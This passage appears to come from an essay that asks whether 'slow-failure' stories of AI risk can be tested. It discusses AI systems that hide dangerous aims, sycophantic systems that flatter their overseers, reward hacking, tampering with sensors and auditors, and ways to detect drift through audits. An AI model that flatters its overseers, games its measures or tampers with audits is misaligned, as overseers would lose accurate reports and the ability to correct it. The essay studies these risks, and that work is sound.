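Karnofsky is mostly concerned with AI systems that hide dangerous aims, but slow-failure stories don't require such systems. He borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to steal the money, and others are sycophants who want to please the child now, even if it harms him later. A company run by sycophants would be enough for a slow failure, and the child would get glowing reports.

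The Lance Armstrong problem can arise with sycophants too, because developers who reward a system for satisfying auditors will tend to get one that does so whether or not its answers are right. Karnofsky mentions random audits in which people look especially hard for the right answer and penalize the system for wrong answers that would otherwise have passed. Training on the findings may well improve the system's behaviour, but developers can then no longer use the same audit as an independent check.

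### Are the stories unfalsifiable?

Critics may reasonably ask what would count against slow failure if good readings are compatible with it and bad readings confirm it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the best-known recent version of this complaint, though it is aimed at a different theory. It criticizes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI.

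Barnett and colleagues write that a theory that makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems" is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before they will believe in the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say something similar about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

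Part of this criticism applies to slow-failure stories. Someone who treats every good year as part of the drift is reasoning like the person who suspects the cookies are poisoned. But we know from long experience that colleagues rarely poison each other, and if one did, the victims would soon fall ill. We don't know how often strongly optimized proxies fail, and unnoticed drift may produce no early symptoms.

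Slow-failure stories also make some predictions about earlier systems. Barnett and colleagues say that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to reward). Both are typical of the early stages of Christiano's account. Barnett and colleagues add that developers find and patch such problems, which made chatbots far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But people also find and patch problems in the early years of Christiano's story, and a list of patched problems leaves out any that nobody found. The two views disagree about whether the patches will keep up as AI systems become harder to understand.

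One defender of the doom arguments answers the charge that they are untestable by comparing those who make them to people who warn that a fire will kill a dog. If the other side expects the fire to die down, the warning makes testable predictions. If the other side agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive, neither view can easily be tested before the end. Another defender points out that a claim can be hard to test and still be true, and that we should be suspicious of high confidence in an untestable claim rather than the difficulty of testing it.

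These replies are fair, but they should lower confidence on both sides. If the available evidence fits two views equally well, someone who is 95 per cent sure of either needs some other reason. Theory doesn't provide one, because whether optimizing a proxy does harm depends on the proxy. Neth gives an example in which the goal is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can't exceed 5. If neither x nor y can be negative, raising the proxy to its maximum of 5 reduces x to zero, yet the goal also reaches its maximum, 10.

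### Early drift and late drift

A slow-failure story is easier to test in its early stage than in its late stage. Early on, people can notice the drift and correct it without special tools, as they did with GPT-4o. People who disagree about how common such drift is can look for more cases and count the measures that held up. In the late stage, according to Christiano, people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones, so perhaps no observation would settle the disagreement.

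The period in between is the most useful for testing. Christiano expected that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors would involve intermediate steps with hints of tampering, which a weaker AI system could recognize. If the slow-failure story is right, investigators should therefore find attempts at tampering before they lose the ability to detect them. Clarke argued that human officials who tamper with figures tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police department's crime-tracking system, but that AI systems doing the same might be harder to catch. Shah replied that AI systems are easier to inspect than human brains, though a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution.

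The intermediate period may be short. Christiano guessed that the change from a rather strange world to one that AI was transforming beyond recognition would take 3 to 30 years. If it took three, a problem as hard to spot as the gap in ImageNet's labels, which researchers took eight years to expose, could go unnoticed until the period had ended.

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that societies would drift so far without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), he argues that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit's contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that slows them down. People interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers later smashed threshing machines, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023.

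The stories do have this gap, but the examples don't fill it. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The machine-breakers could also see that they were losing work, whereas people in a slow failure may be comfortable and have nothing obvious to protest about. Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answered that companies would use their growing wealth to shape law and public opinion in favour of replacing people.

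Protests are also an unreliable sign of drift. Jedlička observes that the public response to a round of lay-offs depends less on whether AI really caused them than on whom people blame. Protests could therefore break out when nothing has drifted, or be absent despite a great deal of drift.

His argument that AI will spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China is more useful for testing. Countries that adopt it slowly could serve as a comparison group for those that adopt it quickly, as some American states did in the study of No Child Left Behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push reluctant countries into adopting AI too, so researchers may have limited time to make this comparison.

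### What should change people's minds?

The strongest evidence against slow-failure stories would be a run of strongly optimized measures, named in advance, that pass independent audits. Suppose a believer in these stories expects half of such measures to drift within five years, a critic expects a tenth to, and they agree beforehand on 20 to follow. If the audit catches 90 per cent of drifted measures and passes 95 per cent of sound ones, the believer should expect 10 or 11 to pass and the critic about 17. If 18 pass, that result is about 650 times as likely under the critic's estimate as under the believer's.

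If the audit has a power of only 20 per cent, the believer should expect 17 or 18 to pass and the critic about 19. Then 18 passes would be about equally likely on either view. The calculation also treats the 20 measures as independent, but 20 benchmarks with the same flaw would be closer to a single test.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other indicators: AI's share of GDP, recorded separately from the shares of labour and capital; the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make; how much AI systems spend without supervision; how complex laws become; and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They admit that many of the societal systems involved have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. Most of the indicators would also rise with any widespread use of AI, good or bad, and the paper leaves open how to tell AI that helps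 people from AI that displaces their influence.

Democratic influence is the most promising of these indicators because it is closest to the control people might lose. Officials could test it each year by picking several AI-run services at random, ordering a change to each that lowers its target score or costs money, and having outsiders check whether the change happened. In Christiano's story, people could at first still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. A government that can reverse decisions only when little is lost by doing so may already be in that position.

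| Observation | Favours | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Most measures on a list agreed in advance pass powerful audits | Tracking | Real drift may be unlike the planted cases |
| Auditors still find most planted distortions as AI systems improve | Tracking | The planted cases may be too easy |
| Officials reverse a profitable use of AI, and outsiders confirm it | Tracking | They may have chosen an easy case |
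| A powerful audit finds drift in measures that had looked good for years | Drift | Someone may have picked the worst cases |
| Problems go unnoticed for longer and longer | Drift | Auditors may be working through old problems |
| AI systems tamper with sensors or auditors outside tests designed to provoke it | Drift | People may simply be looking harder |
| Another year of growth, high ratings or patched faults | Neither | Both sides expected it |

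Even a long run of passes would be evidence only about systems like those already audited. Auditors would have to repeat the tests as AI systems became more capable, using planted distortions designed by systems at least as capable as those under audit. If auditors began to miss more of the distortions, later clean results would be weaker evidence, and people could see this while every other measure still looked good.
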